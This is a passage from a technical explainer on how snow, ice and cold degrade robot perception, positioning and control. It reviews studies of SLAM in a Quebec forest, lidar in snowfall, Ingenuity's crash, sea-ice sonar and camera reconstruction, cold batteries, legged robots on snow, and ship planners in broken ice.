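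Even a perfect exposure of smooth snow contains little to track. Positioning software looks for features, small distinctive patches such as corners, and calculates the camera's motion from how they shift between images. Nearby features are the most useful. A stereo camera calculates the distance $Z$ to a feature from its disparity $d$, the shift in pixels between the left and right images:

$$Z=\frac{fB}{d},\qquad \delta Z\approx\frac{Z^2}{fB}\,\delta d$$

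Here $f$ is the focal length in pixels, $B$ is the distance between the lenses, and $\delta d$ is the error in the disparity. With $f=1{,}000$ and $B=12$ cm, an error of half a pixel changes the estimated distance to a feature by about 10 cm if the feature is 5 metres away, and by about 10 metres if it is 50 metres away. The ground just ahead, in the lower half of the image, therefore gives the best measure of forward motion, but fresh snow covers it.

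Boxan and colleagues measured this loss for three camera methods. ORB-SLAM3 found 56% of its features in the lower half of the image in summer and 1.8% in winter. For cuVSLAM, the share fell from 74.5% to 0.8%. DROID-SLAM uses a neural network that gives each part of the image a confidence weight, and the lower half's share of that weight fell from 41% to 2.9%. It selects a new key frame only when the image has changed enough. Over ten seconds of driving, it selected 25 key frames in summer and one in winter, because blank snow changes so little from one image to the next that a moving vehicle can appear almost stationary.

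Distance errors rose as the features disappeared. ORB-SLAM3's error stayed below 1.8% when it had at least 1,000 features in the lower half, but rose steeply when it had fewer than 500. In summer it always had at least 1,000. DROID-SLAM's error exceeded 30% where its weights were lowest. Unlike an overconfident classifier, it had lowered its confidence in the right places, but it still had to calculate a position from what remained.

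The loss was smaller on ploughed roads and with a rear-facing camera, which captured the robot's own tracks. A developer could use these tracks for odometry, but they won't help the robot recognise the place later because the next snowfall covers them.

Featureless ground is also the most likely reason NASA lost its Ingenuity helicopter on Mars. The helicopter's software calculated position, velocity and attitude from the apparent motion of rocks and ridges in images from a downward-looking camera. According to *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024), by JPL, the NASA laboratory that built the helicopter, engineers designed this system for pebbly, flat terrain and up to five flights. Ingenuity made 72 flights in almost three years and ended up among steep, nearly featureless sand ripples.

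On 18 January 2024, Ingenuity climbed to 12 metres, hovered, and began to descend after 19 seconds. About a second later, its navigation system could no longer find enough features to track. The helicopter touched down with a high sideways speed, probably on the slope of a ripple, and pitched and rolled so abruptly that all four rotor blades snapped. The investigators, who had no witnesses or flight recorder, consider this the most likely of several possible sequences. SpaceNews reports that Håvard Grip, the helicopter's first chief pilot, also named steep local slopes as a possible contributing cause. JPL's *Ingenuity's View of Sand Ripples During Flight 70* (2024) records that less than four weeks earlier, on its 70th flight, the helicopter had crossed the widest stretch of rippled sand it had ever flown over. It could still fly afterwards, but that success outside its design conditions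 was a poor guide to flight 72.

### Lidar in falling and settled snow

Lidar measures distance by timing laser pulses. It supplies its own light, so it works in the dark. A snowflake can reflect part of a pulse, which creates a false point in the data and leaves less light to detect objects behind it. Ice or mud on the sensor's window blocks the pulses altogether. A vehicle may therefore brake when nothing is in its way or fail to detect a real obstacle.

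Developers can filter out snowflakes by deleting points that have few close neighbours. The survey *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026) warns that this works only for sparse flakes. In dense snow, the false points are close together, so the filter keeps them all. Another type of filter deletes weak reflections, but some real objects also reflect weakly because of their material or colour.

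Settled snow affects lidar differently. *Beyond the Snowflakes* (Yang and Bos, 2026) tested five car detectors on lidar scans from Michigan's Upper Peninsula. All five were trained only on clear-weather data, yet they detected cars more accurately as snowfall got heavier. Snowflakes made up as much as 28% of the points in a scan. Removing these points raised accuracy by 6.7% on average, but accuracy still improved with heavier snowfall, so the flakes were not causing the trend.

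Yang and Bos found that cars returned more laser points in heavier snowfall, with a correlation of 0.82 between snowfall intensity and the average number of points on a car. Distance to the cars showed no significant trend. They propose that the points increase because a layer of snow makes a car bigger and less shiny. Clean paint reflects a slanting pulse away from the sensor, whereas snow scatters some of the light back to it. Their measurements of clean and snow-covered cars support this explanation. The driving data alone would be weaker evidence, because heavy snow fell on particular days and streets that may have differed in other ways. The team has not yet studied pedestrians, so the result may not apply to them.

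Simulators usually include only the snow in the air. Studies that rely on them typically report that detection steadily worsens as snowfall increases. The Michigan results showed the opposite, so adding more simulated flakes would widen this gap between simulation and reality.

For positioning, software compares the shape of each new scan with earlier ones. A common method, called iterative closest point, pairs each point $p_i$ in the new scan with a nearby point $q_i$ in the old one, finds the movement that brings the pairs closest together, and repeats. If the rotation is already correct, one version chooses the shift $t$ that minimises

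$$\sum_i \left(n_i\cdot(p_i+t-q_i)\right)^2$$

where $n_i$ is the direction perpendicular to the surface at $q_i$. Between two long, smooth snowbanks, every $n_i$ points sideways or up. Moving the scan forward by 1 metre or 10 metres leaves the sum unchanged, which is why a tunnel of snowbanks like the one in Quebec gives so little information about forward progress. Trees that stick out above the banks restore some of the missing information.

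### Radar on uneven ground

Radar uses radio waves, which are about 4 millimetres long at the usual automotive frequency. It seems well suited to the Arctic because poor light has little effect on it and bad weather affects it less than it affects cameras and lidar. Possenti and colleagues list two main environmental weaknesses. Dirt or water on the radar's cover weakens the signal, and a wave that bounces off several surfaces arrives late or from the wrong direction, which makes the radar detect a "ghost object" where there is nothing.

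Rotating radars like the one in the Quebec forest also make errors when the vehicle tilts, because they scan only a single plane. On level ground, that plane cuts through trees and walls. If a radar 1.5 metres above the ground tips forward by 10 degrees, the centre of its beam hits the ground about 8.5 metres ahead ($1.5/\tan 10^\circ$), and the software may treat that reflection as a wall. Behind the vehicle, the beam points at the sky and the radar receives no reflection.

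In *Toward Teach and Repeat Across Seasonal Deep Snow Accumulation*, Boxan, Krawciw and colleagues (2025) used a method in which a person drives a route once and the robot repeats it by matching new radar scans to stored ones. As the robot crossed a snowbank onto a ploughed road, its radar tilted and the scans no longer lined up. The software wrongly placed the robot to the right of its path, so the controller drove it off the path to correct an offset that did not exist. This continued until the radar was level again and the position estimate recovered. Such errors occurred even when the robot repeated a route less than an hour after learning it, because small deviations from its own tracks changed the tilt.

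### Sonar beneath the ice

Water absorbs and scatters light, so robots beneath the ice depend heavily on sound. A multibeam sonar sends out a fan of sound pulses and calculates the shape of the ice from the direction and travel time of each echo. Sound travels at about 1,440 metres per second in seawater near its freezing point. Software that assumes 1,500 metres per second, a typical value for warmer water, would calculate that ice 20 metres away is 20.8 metres away.

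*Benchmarking 3D Reconstruction for Under-Ice Robotic Perception in Arctic Environments* (Orbán, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a sonar that covered a fan 120 degrees wide, usually from about 20 metres below the ice. At that depth, the ice at the edge of the fan is about 40 metres from the sonar. If the software's estimate of the vehicle's roll is wrong by one degree, flat ice appears to slope, and its height at the edge is off by about 60 cm. Echoes that bounce more than once also add points where there is no ice. The team first tried to remove these points with an automatic filter, but it also deleted real parts of the ice, so they removed the outliers by hand. A robot that has to react to the ice as it travels can't wait for manual corrections.

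A simpler sonar may not detect the hazard at all. *A New Concept for an Obstacle Avoidance System* (2017) describes plans to send an underwater glider into Greenland's Jakobshavn fjord, which is full of icebergs of unknown shape and size. The glider used a single-beam acoustic altimeter to avoid hitting the seafloor. The paper describes this as inadequate among icebergs and proposes a new system. A single beam measures distance in only one direction, which is enough over a gently sloping seabed but not near a wall of ice with an overhang.

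### Nine positioning methods over one year

The Quebec study by Boxan and colleagues tested cameras, lidar and radar on the same robot in the same places. The team drove six routes, from a 300-metre paved loop to 2.2 kilometres of forest road and stone quarry, and repeated each one nine to twelve times over a year to collect the 64 kilometres of recordings. Temperatures ranged from −34 to 25 °C. *FoMo*, a companion paper on the data (Boxan, Jeanson and colleagues, 2026), reports that snow covered the ground for five months. The snow was more than a metre deep in the open, and roadside banks were often over three metres high. The site has a subarctic climate but lies at 47° north, so the recordings include no polar night, sea ice or treeless tundra.

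The team processed the recordings with nine methods. The baseline used only wheel rotation and inertial sensors, which measure turning and acceleration. Three of the others used lidar, two used radar and three used a stereo camera. Several of these also used inertial sensors.

Satellite receivers on the robot provided the true positions but not reliable orientations, so the team devised its own error measure. It divides a run into overlapping windows whose start and end are 100 to 300 metres apart in a straight line. In each window after the first, it aligns the estimated path with the true one using the last half of the previous window. It then calculates

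$$\text{error}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\lVert q_{i}-\hat p_{i}\rVert}{d_i}$$

where $q_i$ is the true end point of window $i$, $\hat p_i$ is the estimated end point after alignment, $d_i$ is the straight-line distance between the true start and end, and $n$ is the number of windows. An error of 3.6% means that the estimate is 3.6 metres off after 100 metres.

A run counted as a failure if the software stopped producing positions before 95% of the run's duration had passed. If the software kept running but placed the robot in the wrong part of the forest, the run had a large error but did not count as a failure. The averages exclude failed runs, so methods that tend to fail on the hardest routes look better than they are.

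The baseline's average error was 3.6%. It was lowest on the paved loop and reached 5.6% on a steep off-trail route. Odometry that used cameras, lidar or radar was 10 percentage points worse on average, but the results varied widely by sensor. All the lidar methods beat the baseline overall, while the radar methods and most of the camera results were far worse. The errors can also be compared with scores achieved elsewhere by each method or in an earlier study of the same approach.

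| Method | Sensor | Error in the forest | Published error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Wheels, inertial | 3.6% | 1.0% (car in a drifting test) |
| KISS-ICP | Lidar | Below 1% | 0.61% (road driving) |
| 2Fast-2Lamaa | Lidar, inertial | 1.4% | 0.3% (road driving) |
| ORORA | Radar | 13% | 4.05% (road driving) |
| cuVSLAM | Camera | 8.7% | 0.29% (indoor drone) |
| ORB-SLAM3 | Camera, inertial | About 26% | 0.6% (indoor drone) |

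The figure for 2Fast-2Lamaa includes a final correction of the whole path, while the others are for odometry alone. cuVSLAM, the best camera method on average, had an error 30 times its published error. Snow accounts for only part of the difference, since the forest also has rough ground, dense vegetation and trees that look alike. The averages also include summer, and the published scores come from different sensors and use slightly different error measures.

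The team tuned a method's published settings only if it failed on the easiest route. An engineer with a month to adapt ORB-SLAM3 to this forest would probably get a much better result, so the figures measure how well the methods transfer, not the best they can do. But the test was lenient in that the team processed the recordings afterwards and gave the software every image and scan, whereas a computer on a moving robot may have to skip some. The lidar was also an expensive type with 128 beams and a wide vertical view, and it could detect the treetops above the snowbanks.

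Most of these failures can't be attributed to machine learning. DROID-SLAM is built around a neural network, but most of the other methods consist mainly of geometry and hand-tuned thresholds. Their developers chose features and thresholds that suited cities, buildings and level roads. A hand-written rule can be as narrow as a training set, but there may be no data to inspect for gaps.

Some of the recorded failures had little to do with the forest. For example, one lidar method failed on one route because a number in the inertial data grew too large for its storage format. But the other radar method, Radar Teach and Repeat, failed in 17% of its runs, mostly at a creek crossing where the robot suddenly pitched downhill and the tilted radar returned too few usable points.

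### Matching places that look alike

SLAM software can correct its drift when it recognises a place it has visited before, a step called loop closure. It then adjusts the whole path to fit both the odometry and the matches. In a simplified form that ignores rotation, it finds the positions $x_i$ that minimise

$$\sum_i \lVert x_{i+1}-x_i-u_i\rVert^2+\sum_{(i,j)} w_{ij}\,\lVert x_j-x_i-z_{ij}\rVert^2$$

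where $u_i$ is the movement measured by odometry, $z_{ij}$ is the offset between two positions according to a match, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight of that match. A correct match removes drift. A false one declares that two distant places are almost the same, with $z_{ij}$ close to zero, and the squared penalty then pulls them together and bends the path in between.

Loop closure greatly improved ORB-SLAM3, from 22 percentage points worse than the baseline to 0.5 points worse. But it made Navtech-Radar-SLAM, which adds place recognition to the ORORA odometry in the table, much less accurate on the five routes beyond the paved loop. In 48 runs on those routes, the system found 9,860 matches, while Boxan and colleagues had expected 58. One revisit can produce more than one match, but the great majority were false, and they raised the average error by 44 percentage points. On the paved loop, which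 has buildings, loop closure reduced the error by 3.6 points.

The team attributes the false matches to forest roads that look alike, especially to a radar that captures only a coarse, flat slice of them. The system accepted matches using a fixed threshold and could not reject bad ones later. DROID-SLAM found even more false matches, about 22,000 on the longest route alone, but its network limited their effect by giving each one a confidence weight, and its average error rose by only half a point.

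Place recognition was poor in every season, so a developer who tested only in winter might have blamed the poor results on snow.

### How the seasons differed

Boxan and colleagues compared seasons on two long routes by measuring each method's error in estimating distance travelled over 10-metre stretches. The baseline's median error rose from just under 0.9% in summer to 1.8% in autumn and winter. WILN, a lidar method, stayed below 0.6% in all three seasons. Radar showed little seasonal trend. ORB-SLAM3 did about as well in autumn as in summer, while cuVSLAM and DROID-SLAM were already significantly worse by autumn. The comparison leaves out spring, when thaw and refreezing can change the ground quickly, because there were too few recordings.

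The team concludes that lidar and radar positioning is robust to seasonal change and camera positioning is not. The radar conclusion needs qualifying because the seasonal measure compares only distances, not direction, and much of the radar error came from heading. A method that is equally inaccurate in every season can also score well on this measure.

### Using an old map in a new season

Many northern vehicles will repeat the same routes, for example between a mine and its camp, so their operators want to map each route once and reuse the map. Boxan and colleagues built maps from recordings made in June, October and January, then tested five methods on runs from August, November and March. Each run began within a metre of the map's starting point.

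2Fast-2Lamaa did best, with errors close to those of its ordinary odometry, although they exceeded 2% in two combinations involving winter. WILN usually kept running, but its error reached 44.5% when it used a summer map in winter. Radar Teach and Repeat lost its position at the start whenever either recording came from winter, except in one test with a summer map used in winter, where it lasted for 10% of the run. ORB-SLAM3 lost track within 100 metres in every test with a different recording, and cuVSLAM never started. Both also failed with maps from the same season, so a recent map would not have helped.

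This is a hard test because no method could update its map between seasons, whereas a robot that drove the route every week could add each change as it occurred. Some failures may also be due more to the software than to the environment. 2Fast-2Lamaa failed in parts of the November recording where nothing notable had happened, and the team suspects a programming error.

In live trials in the same forest in March 2025, the team's robot tried to repeat a route of about 570 metres using maps made in November, January and earlier in March. With radar and the January map, it drove 92% of the route by itself. With the November map, made before any snow had fallen, it lost its position at a sharp turn in the snow and never recovered it, even after an operator moved the robot along. The robot had also changed from wheels to tracks since November and could no longer turn on the spot, so the outdated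 map may not fully explain the failure.

Lidar worked better, but it also failed with the November map where the ploughed snow stood up to three metres high, because the software could not match snowbanks to a map that had none. Boxan and colleagues fixed this by discarding every point less than 1.5 metres above the sensor, which left mostly trees and other tall objects. They note that this may not work on tundra or an ice sheet, where there is little above that height. The evidence for lidar is only descriptive, because the robot's battery ran out and corrupted the logs.

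### A simulation that reversed the ranking

Under sea ice, a camera has no trees to rely on, and the ice itself has little visible texture. Sonar can measure the ice's shape but not its colour or how much light it lets through, which matter for research on heat and on life beneath the ice. Orbán and colleagues therefore tested whether photographs could recover the shape as well. They used images taken by a remotely operated vehicle in the Arctic on 5 May 2020, during the MOSAiC expedition, and compared the results with multibeam sonar from the same dive.

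One method was photogrammetry, which matches features across overlapping photographs and triangulates their positions. The other was Depth Anything V3, a neural network that estimates depth from an image's appearance and was trained on pictures taken on land. The team also ran both in a simulator. They built its ice from real sonar measurements, copied the geometry of the real camera and sonar, and added scattering and uneven loss of light to imitate the water. The table gives the root-mean-square distance between each reconstruction and the sonar surface.

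| Method | Real Arctic images | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Photogrammetry | 0.55 m | 10.21 m |
| Learned depth model | 1.21 m | 0.32 m |

In simulation, the learned model's error was about one-thirtieth of photogrammetry's, so a developer who relied on the simulation would have chosen the learned model. In the Arctic, its error was more than twice photogrammetry's. The performance gap, measured as the difference between a method's error in simulation and in the Arctic, was 0.9 metres for the learned model and 9.7 metres for photogrammetry, so choosing the method with the smaller gap would also have been a mistake.

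The simulated ice had a realistic shape but the wrong appearance. Its low-contrast surface and uniform lighting left photogrammetry with few features to match, but the consistent surface and lighting made depth easier for the network to estimate. Real water was cloudy in places, and the scattered light and unfamiliar scenes made the images unlike the network's training data. Sharpening the real images and reducing their haze improved some local detail but did not close the sim-to-real gap.

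The real-world comparison uses only about 160 images, from the best of four areas. In the other three, photogrammetry produced incomplete or unstable shapes, and the learned model usually produced nothing that the team could align with the sonar. The model's 1.21-metre figure therefore comes from a rare success. Photogrammetry also had an advantage because it started from the vehicle's recorded positions, while the network had to estimate the camera's movement from the images. A second photogrammetry program, COLMAP, could not produce a stable result from the Arctic images. The evidence supports the reversal between simulation and reality much better than it supports photogrammetry as a dependable method under ice.

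In a preliminary experiment, the team trained small models to predict whether photogrammetry would produce a reconstruction, based on properties of the photographs such as sharpness, brightness and the number of features. The best model was right 85% of the time on batches from five surveys. A robot could use such predictions to rely on sonar where its photographs are likely to fail, but the model does not predict whether a reconstruction will be accurate.

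## How cold, snow and ice change the way vehicles move

Even with a perfect position estimate, a vehicle can go wrong in the cold because its commands no longer have the effects they had in training. Most simulators leave out factors such as a weakening battery, cold motors and soft ground, which matter a great deal in an Arctic winter.

### Cold batteries, stiff joints and icing

The internal resistance of a lithium battery rises as the battery cools. The voltage that reaches the motors is

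$$V=E-IR$$

where $E$ is the battery's voltage with nothing connected, $I$ is the current and $R$ is the internal resistance. Suppose a drone has a 16-volt battery and its motors draw 40 amps. With a warm resistance of 0.02 ohms, the motors get 15.2 volts. If the cold triples the resistance, they get 13.6 volts, and a drone that its makers set to land at 14 volts will come down with much of its charge unused. The loss is greatest when the current is high, as in a climb or a gust.

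A policy trained at constant voltage relies on a given command always producing the same thrust. In the cold, the battery's voltage drops, so the same command produces less thrust and the drone sinks. If the policy responds by raising the throttle, the motors draw more current and the voltage falls further.

Cold thickens the grease in actuators, the motors and gears that move joints and control surfaces. Part of the torque then goes into overcoming friction, so a robot's leg arrives late and may stop short. The policy may respond to the delay by commanding more movement, which makes the leg overshoot. The grease warms with use, so a correction measured at the start of a run may be wrong ten minutes later.

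Ice on a propeller distorts the blades, which reduces thrust and increases drag. On a wing, it lowers the maximum lift and raises the stall speed, which is proportional to $1/\sqrt{C_{L,\max}}$, where $C_{L,\max}$ is the wing's maximum lift coefficient. If ice cuts that coefficient by 30%, an aircraft that stalls at 15 metres per second with a clean wing will stall at about 18. A policy that learned to approach at 17 metres per second with a clean wing would then stall the aircraft.

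### Hardware faults in two army exercises

Breaking Defense's *Frozen tablets and downed drones* reports on a US Army exercise in Alaska in early 2026, where many drones could fly for at most ten minutes at full throttle once the temperature fell below −20 degrees (apparently Fahrenheit, about −29 °C). Tablets cracked at around −40. Carbon-fibre drones coped well with the cold, but Styrofoam ones did not. Chargers with heating packs and insulated batteries helped, but the soldiers did not have enough of them. A technician praised one model that could fly for up to three hours in the cold, but the soldiers had not found a small drone that could fly consistently in anything more than light rain or dry snow.

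An American brigade had similar trouble in Germany in the winter of 2025, according to Defense One's *Chilling effects*. Drawing on a stock of more than 150, it flew drones through heavy cloud, freezing rain, sleet and snow. Propellers iced over, some drones broke and others crashed. Freezing temperatures halved flight times. Germany was much warmer than Alaska, but icing needs liquid water and is often worst just below freezing. A drone that passes a test in deep, dry cold may therefore still fail in freezing drizzle.

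Both articles mainly report hardware failures. A cracked tablet is useless whatever software it runs, and no control policy can keep a drone in the air when its propellers are too iced to lift it. Neither article describes a failure of navigation or control software. That is weak evidence that the software worked, because both articles rely on what soldiers told reporters and neither breaks down the crashes by cause.

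A useful way to separate the two is to ask whether different software would have saved the same machine. Suppose a drone normally flies for 24 minutes and its software turns it back after 11. If the cold halves its flight time, it will crash one minute into the return trip. This is a software failure, even though the cold weakened the battery, because a drone that estimated its remaining range from the measured voltage and current could have turned back earlier and got home.

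### Slipping on ice

On the ground, the slip ratio measures how much of a commanded movement is lost:

$$s=1-\frac{v_{\text{actual}}}{v_{\text{commanded}}}$$

A vehicle that is commanded to drive at 2 metres per second but advances at 1.4 has a slip ratio of 0.3. The ratio is 0 if the vehicle moves as commanded, 1 if its wheels spin on the spot, and negative if it slides downhill faster than commanded. With a constant slip ratio of 0.3, software that relies on commanded speed will calculate that the vehicle has travelled 100 metres when it has travelled only 70. Developers can correct for constant slip, but on patchy ice slip changes from one metre to the next. It also differs between the left and right wheels, which turns the vehicle as well as slowing it.

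Legged robots have the same problem. A foot slips if its sideways push exceeds $\mu N$, where $N$ is the force pressing it into the ground and $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction. The foot can push at up to 45 degrees from the vertical when $\mu=1$, but at less than 6 degrees when $\mu=0.1$, a plausible value for ice. Training a policy only at $\mu=1$ does not penalize strides that need that much friction, even though they would slip on ice.

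In *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (2026), a walking robot with such a policy fell in three of ten forward walks on wet vinyl, a stand-in for ice. With a policy trained on varied friction, it did not fall in ten walks, although it slipped with both policies when walking backward. The difference suggests that varied friction helped, but it could be luck. If the two policies were equally good, all three falls would happen with the first policy about one time in ten.

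### Snow that gives way

Rigid ground supplies its full friction as soon as a foot touches it. Soft ground has to deform first. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization*, use a model of this for a six-legged robot. Leaving out its damping terms, the forces on a round foot are

$$F_N=A\,k\,\delta^m,\qquad F_T=(aA+\mu F_N)\,\tanh\left(0.715\,\frac{\xi}{K}\right)$$

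$F_N$ is the upward force on a foot of area $A$ that has sunk to depth $\delta$. The constants $k$ and $m$ describe how strongly the ground resists sinking, and $k$ also depends on the size of the foot. $F_T$ is the horizontal grip after the foot has slipped a distance $\xi$. The constant $a$ measures how well the ground sticks together, and $K$ is a length that depends on the ground. The function $\tanh$ rises from 0 towards 1 as the foot slips further.

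According to the second formula, a foot gets no grip until it slips. It has 61% of the available grip after slipping $K$ and 89% after $2K$. A policy trained on rigid ground pushes off as though all the grip were there from the start, so every step is shorter than intended. The robot also has to lift its feet out of the holes they make. Real snow is more complicated than these formulas, because its constants change with temperature, wind and age, and each footstep packs it down for the next one.

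Simulating loose ground in detail makes it hard to simulate the robot's reactions. *Towards An Adaptive Locomotion Strategy For Quadruped Rovers* (2025) used two programs to study a four-legged robot on sandy slopes. Isaac Sim, a common robot simulator, could run the controller in real time but treated the slope as a rigid surface. ANSYS-Rocky simulated the grains but could not run the controller in a full feedback loop. The team therefore recorded leg movements in Isaac Sim and replayed them in ANSYS-Rocky, where the simulated robot could not react if it began to sink.

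*Toward Lunar Legged Robots* (2026) describes a field test on imitation lunar soil of Magnecko, a robot whose policy was trained in a simulator with rigid contacts. The robot crossed loose, crater-like ground, but its feet sank and slipped, and the team had to adapt the commands. The team also suspended part of the robot's weight to imitate lunar gravity. Dry soil behaves differently from snow, which can melt and refreeze, so the test supports only the general point that a policy trained on rigid ground can have trouble on soft ground.

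### Legged robots on snow

A policy trained on rigid ground can work on snow despite these differences, as Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020) showed in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*. They trained a policy for ANYmal, a four-legged robot, in a simulator that contained only rigid shapes such as hills and steps. The robot then walked through mud, moss and snow outdoors without retuning.

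The policy used joint and inertial sensors but no cameras or lidar. In training, a "teacher" policy first learned to walk using information that only a simulator can supply, such as the exact shape and friction of the ground. A "student" policy then learned to imitate the teacher using only a history of sensor readings, from which it had to infer what the ground was like. A foot that sinks 10 cm into snow produces readings somewhat like those of a foot that steps off a 10 cm ledge, which may be why training on rigid steps prepared the robot for snow. If so, training data can cover a condition's effects on the robot without containing the condition itself.

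With Lee and colleagues' new controller, a walking robot averaged 0.45 metres per second on moss and 0.34 in mud, about twice its speeds with an older controller. They gave no figures for snow. On a wet whiteboard, the robot fell with the older controller but kept walking with the new one. The team said that simulators of the time could not represent snow, and argued that simulators might not need to. But the robot had no cameras, so it had to walk cautiously and would walk off a cliff if commanded to.

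Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, added a map of the terrain ahead so that the robot could adjust its steps in advance. Snow makes the map unreliable because it can look like a solid obstacle or reflect so much light that it is missing from the map, and because the robot's feet sink below the mapped surface. Slipping also makes the position estimate drift, which shifts the map relative to the feet. The policy learned to combine the map with the joint readings, and the team reported no falls.

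Wang and colleagues restricted what a learned policy can make the robot do. Their policy proposes joint positions, and a second program calculates the motor torques 500 times a second, subject to limits on torque, joint angle and foot slip. Another network estimates friction as the robot walks, and the second program adjusts the slip limits to match. In 20 simulated runs on slopes and stairs, the robot had 3 hazardous events, such as a long slip or a joint collision, compared with 14 for each of two learned policies without these limits.

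The team then tested the real robot indoors on oil-coated plastic film, with plastic wrapped around its feet. With the limits, the robot reached its target speed of 1 metre per second within 0.3 seconds and had no joint collisions. Without them, it took a full second, never quite held the target speed, and later slipped so badly that it exceeded its torque limits and a joint collided. Both runs used the same robot and learned policy, so the bad slip was a failure of control software, not hardware.

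The robot also walked on an ice rink and in deep snow. The team shows these outdoor runs in photographs and video but does not give the number of attempts or falls. Legged robots can clearly walk on snow, but neither this study nor Lee and colleagues' provides a failure rate there, so a robot filmed crossing a snowy slope might still fall often.

### Planning a route through ice that a ship cannot avoid

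Most software for autonomous ships looks for a route without collisions, but in broken sea ice there may be no such route. *AUTO-IceNav* (de Schaetzen, Botros and colleagues, 2024) describes a planner that chooses which ice floes to hit and where to hit them. It is meant for ice-strengthened ships that are not icebreakers.

The planner starts with an overhead map of the floes, which could come from a drone or the ship's own sensors. It divides the water ahead into 2-metre squares and gives each ice-covered square a cost, based on the kinetic energy the ship would lose in a collision there:

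$$\Delta K=U^2\,\frac{m_i m_s(m_i+2m_s)}{2(m_i+m_s)^2}\left(1-\frac{d^2}{r^2}\right)$$

$U$ is the ship's speed, and $m_s$ and $m_i$ are the masses of the ship and the floe. The floe's centre is a distance $d$ from the square, and $r$ is the radius of a circle drawn around the floe. The formula treats the ship and floe as disks and assumes the floe is stationary before the collision.

In the team's simulations, the ship weighed 6,000 tonnes and had a target speed of 2 metres per second, and an average floe weighed about 100 tonnes. The ship loses about 390 kilojoules of kinetic energy when it hits such a floe in the middle. If it hits off-centre, with $d$ at 80% of the floe's radius, the loss falls to 140 kilojoules because the ship pushes the floe aside. The loss is about eight times as large for a floe ten times as heavy. The planner therefore favours paths with small floes and glancing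 blows. It also multiplies each loss by the share of the surrounding water that ice covers, since a floe in dense ice pushes others in front of it.

For each possible route, the planner adds up the costs of the squares that the hull would sweep across, and calculates

$$J=L+\alpha C$$

where $L$ is the length of the route, $C$ is the total collision cost and $\alpha$ sets how many extra metres are worth sailing to avoid a given collision. It builds routes from a stock of short straight and curved segments, with a turning radius of at least 150 metres, and searches for the cheapest combination that reaches a line 500 metres ahead. A second program then refines the route. The ship follows it for 30 seconds, or about 60 metres, before the planner starts again with a new map. Each plan treats the ice as stationary, so replanning is the only allowance for floes that move.

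### From simulated ice to plastic floes

De Schaetzen and colleagues simulated 400 ice fields, each a kilometre long, and sent the ship through every field with each of three planners. One steered straight ahead, another looked for the shortest route through open water, and the third was AUTO-IceNav. The table compares AUTO-IceNav with the straight route. The last column gives the share of ice fields in which AUTO-IceNav had both a lower average impact force and a lower largest impact force than the other two planners.

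| Ice cover | Largest impact force | Energy use | Lowest forces of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −87% | −11% | 89% |
| 30% | −85% | −14% | 89% |
| 40% | −83% | −11% | 74% |
| 50% | −80% | No change | 68% |

AUTO-IceNav's trips took only about 2% longer than the straight ones. The team suspects that AUTO-IceNav's advantage shrinks in denser ice because it plans as if the ice were stationary, but floes move into the planned path.

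The simulated forces are not realistic. The simulator calculates an impact force by dividing the change in momentum by its time step of 0.005 seconds. On the straight route at 20% ice cover, the largest force averaged about a million kilonewtons, enough to slow the ship by 0.85 metres per second in a single step. Real ice crushes over a longer time, so the peak would be far lower. The team acknowledges that some forces may be inflated, although the average forces were the same order of magnitude as in earlier studies.

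The percentages are more dependable than the forces, but the simulator and the planner both assume inelastic collisions with floes of uniform thickness that never split. The simulation therefore cannot test whether those assumptions make the planner choose badly. The simulator also leaves out wind and waves, and the team did not validate it with real-world data.

An earlier version of the planner had already steered a model ship through real ice. In *Real-Time Navigation for Autonomous Surface Vehicles In Ice-Covered Waters*, de Schaetzen, Botros and colleagues (2023) report eight trials in a 76-metre ice tank in Newfoundland, the first fully autonomous trips along the tank's whole length. They say the ship avoided larger floes in favour of smaller ones, but they give no measurements from the tank and did not test other planners there.

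That tank was unavailable for the later study, so the team used a room-temperature basin and about 300 pieces of polypropylene, a plastic slightly less dense than water. The model ship was 1.84 metres long, one forty-fifth of full size. At that scale, the 12-millimetre-thick plastic corresponded to ice 54 centimetres thick, less than half the thickness of the simulated floes. The pieces covered 30% of the water, and the ship made 20 trips with each of the three planners.

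The starting arrangement of the plastic floes varied, so the authors rated its difficulty from photographs without knowing which planner had been used. AUTO-IceNav did an estimated 29% less work on the floes than the next-best planner in easy arrangements, 52% less in medium ones and 48% less in hard ones. The easy comparison is weak because the open-water planner made only three trips through easy arrangements.

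The basin tests could not show whether avoiding ice saves energy. In simulation, the team had set $\alpha$ so that collisions made up the same share of the planned cost as of the ship's energy use. In the basin, the plastic floes resisted the model ship so little that a straight line used the least energy, so the team set $\alpha$ by hand to make the planner avoid them. The trips then took 12–15% longer than straight ones, compared with 2% in simulation. The basin results therefore show that the planner can reduce contact with floes when its developers penalize contact heavily, but not that the detours are worthwhile at sea.

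### Predicting how the floes will move

Zhong, Potenza and Smith (2024), in *Autonomous Navigation in Ice-Covered Waters with Learned Predictions on Ship-Ice Interactions*, tried to remove the assumption that ice stays still. They trained a neural network to predict how a ship's manoeuvre rearranges the floes. The network takes a grid showing how much of each square is ice, along with the ship's outline and the area the ship is about to sweep, and predicts the ice grid after the manoeuvre. Training penalised wrong predictions and any change in the total amount of ice, which discouraged the network from predicting that floes would shrink or grow.

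The planner then favours manoeuvres that change the grid least. In simulation, this change correlated with total collision impulse (0.95) and the ship's loss of kinetic energy (0.77), so it was a reasonable substitute for both. The planner can also predict several manoeuvres in a row, using each predicted grid as the input for the next. This lets it account for floes the ship will already have moved, but errors can accumulate along the route.

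All eight million training examples came from AUTO-IceNav's simulator, two million for each level of ice cover, so the network learned that simulator's rigid floes as well as its ice motion. Zhong and colleagues ran 3,200 simulated trips with four planners. Their own planner did best on every collision measure at every level of ice cover, and its advantage was clearest in dense ice.

The physical test used a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, on dry land. The robot, with a V-shaped bow attached, pushed foam boards across an area of 2.8 by 1.6 metres at 3 cm per second. In 480 runs, the new planner disturbed the boards least at 20%, 30% and 40% cover. Its routes were about as long as the others at 20% and 30% but longer at 40%, probably because the network's predictions were less accurate there. In simulation, its routes were about as long as those of the earlier ice planner at every level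 of cover.

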